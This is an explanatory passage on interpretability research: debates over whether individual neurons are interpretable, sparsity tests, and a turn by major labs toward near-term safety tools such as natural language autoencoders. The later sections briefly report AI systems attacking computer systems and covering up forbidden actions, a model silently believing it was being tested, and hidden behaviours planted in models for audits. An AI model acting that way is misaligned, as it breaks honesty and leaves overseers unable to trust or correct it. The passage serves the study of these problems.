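In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too early. If they are right, much of the argument for dictionary learning becomes unnecessary. A model has a finite number of neurons, chosen by its designers, and the architecture fixes their axes, so nobody has to recover them. Researchers would still need to determine whether neurons are active sparsely and whether they represent meaningful concepts.

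Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the early evidence that neurons are polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread that evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that the Inception v1 neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share.

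Cammarata also retrained the same network with architectural improvements that help deep layers to learn, without changing its size or training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single "car" neuron where a larger network had neurons for many kinds of car. They didn't pack unrelated concepts together, though the theory of superposition predicts that they would.

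In language models, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have developed from a single starting point during training. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. For comparison, the median neuron in the one-layer model of 2023 had scored 0.

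These percentages depend on what counts as one job, which is the same problem as with "dog" and "greyhound". Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on the exact numbers. Each neuron responds to more related topics if weak activity is counted. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so someone with stricter standards could call it polysemantic.

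*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by examining what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In its sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's output is easy to describe, but its inputs have little in common, and an automated description of them didn't mention "John".

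Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally stand for concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable, which partly answers the worry about tacit knowledge.

### How many neurons a model needs

The evidence on sparsity is more mixed. Arora and colleagues had already found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a mixture-of-experts model can do without. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks of each layer to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

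A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), extended this test to 23 open models, with the same limit on the rise in error. The share of neurons needed per token fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. An explanation that lists even 320 neurons per layer is ten times as long as the longest that most of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants would accept.

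The same test provides little information about rare situations. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an original aim of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances. A neuron that barely affects the average error could still matter a great deal in those circumstances.

Researchers have also given neurons practical tests like those given to SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text, without further training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in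 a model.

Other researchers doubt that studying neurons makes networks much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's, because labeling every neuron would not explain how millions of them work together.

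### From complete explanations to nearer uses

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly and measuring its progress by experiment.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. For most of its history, the team had aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

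One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons. Developers can catch some problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and they can study that without a list of everything it could ever think.

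*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one of the newer tools for this, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector match the original. The description replaces an SAE's sparse code, so there is no fixed dictionary and no M to choose. Sentences can combine familiar words in new ways, much as a short code combines atoms.

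During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given such descriptions did better than those using the baseline methods. But training directly rewards the descriptions only for accurate reconstruction, not for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and Lindsey does not yet consider tools of this kind reliable enough to be a main line of defence.
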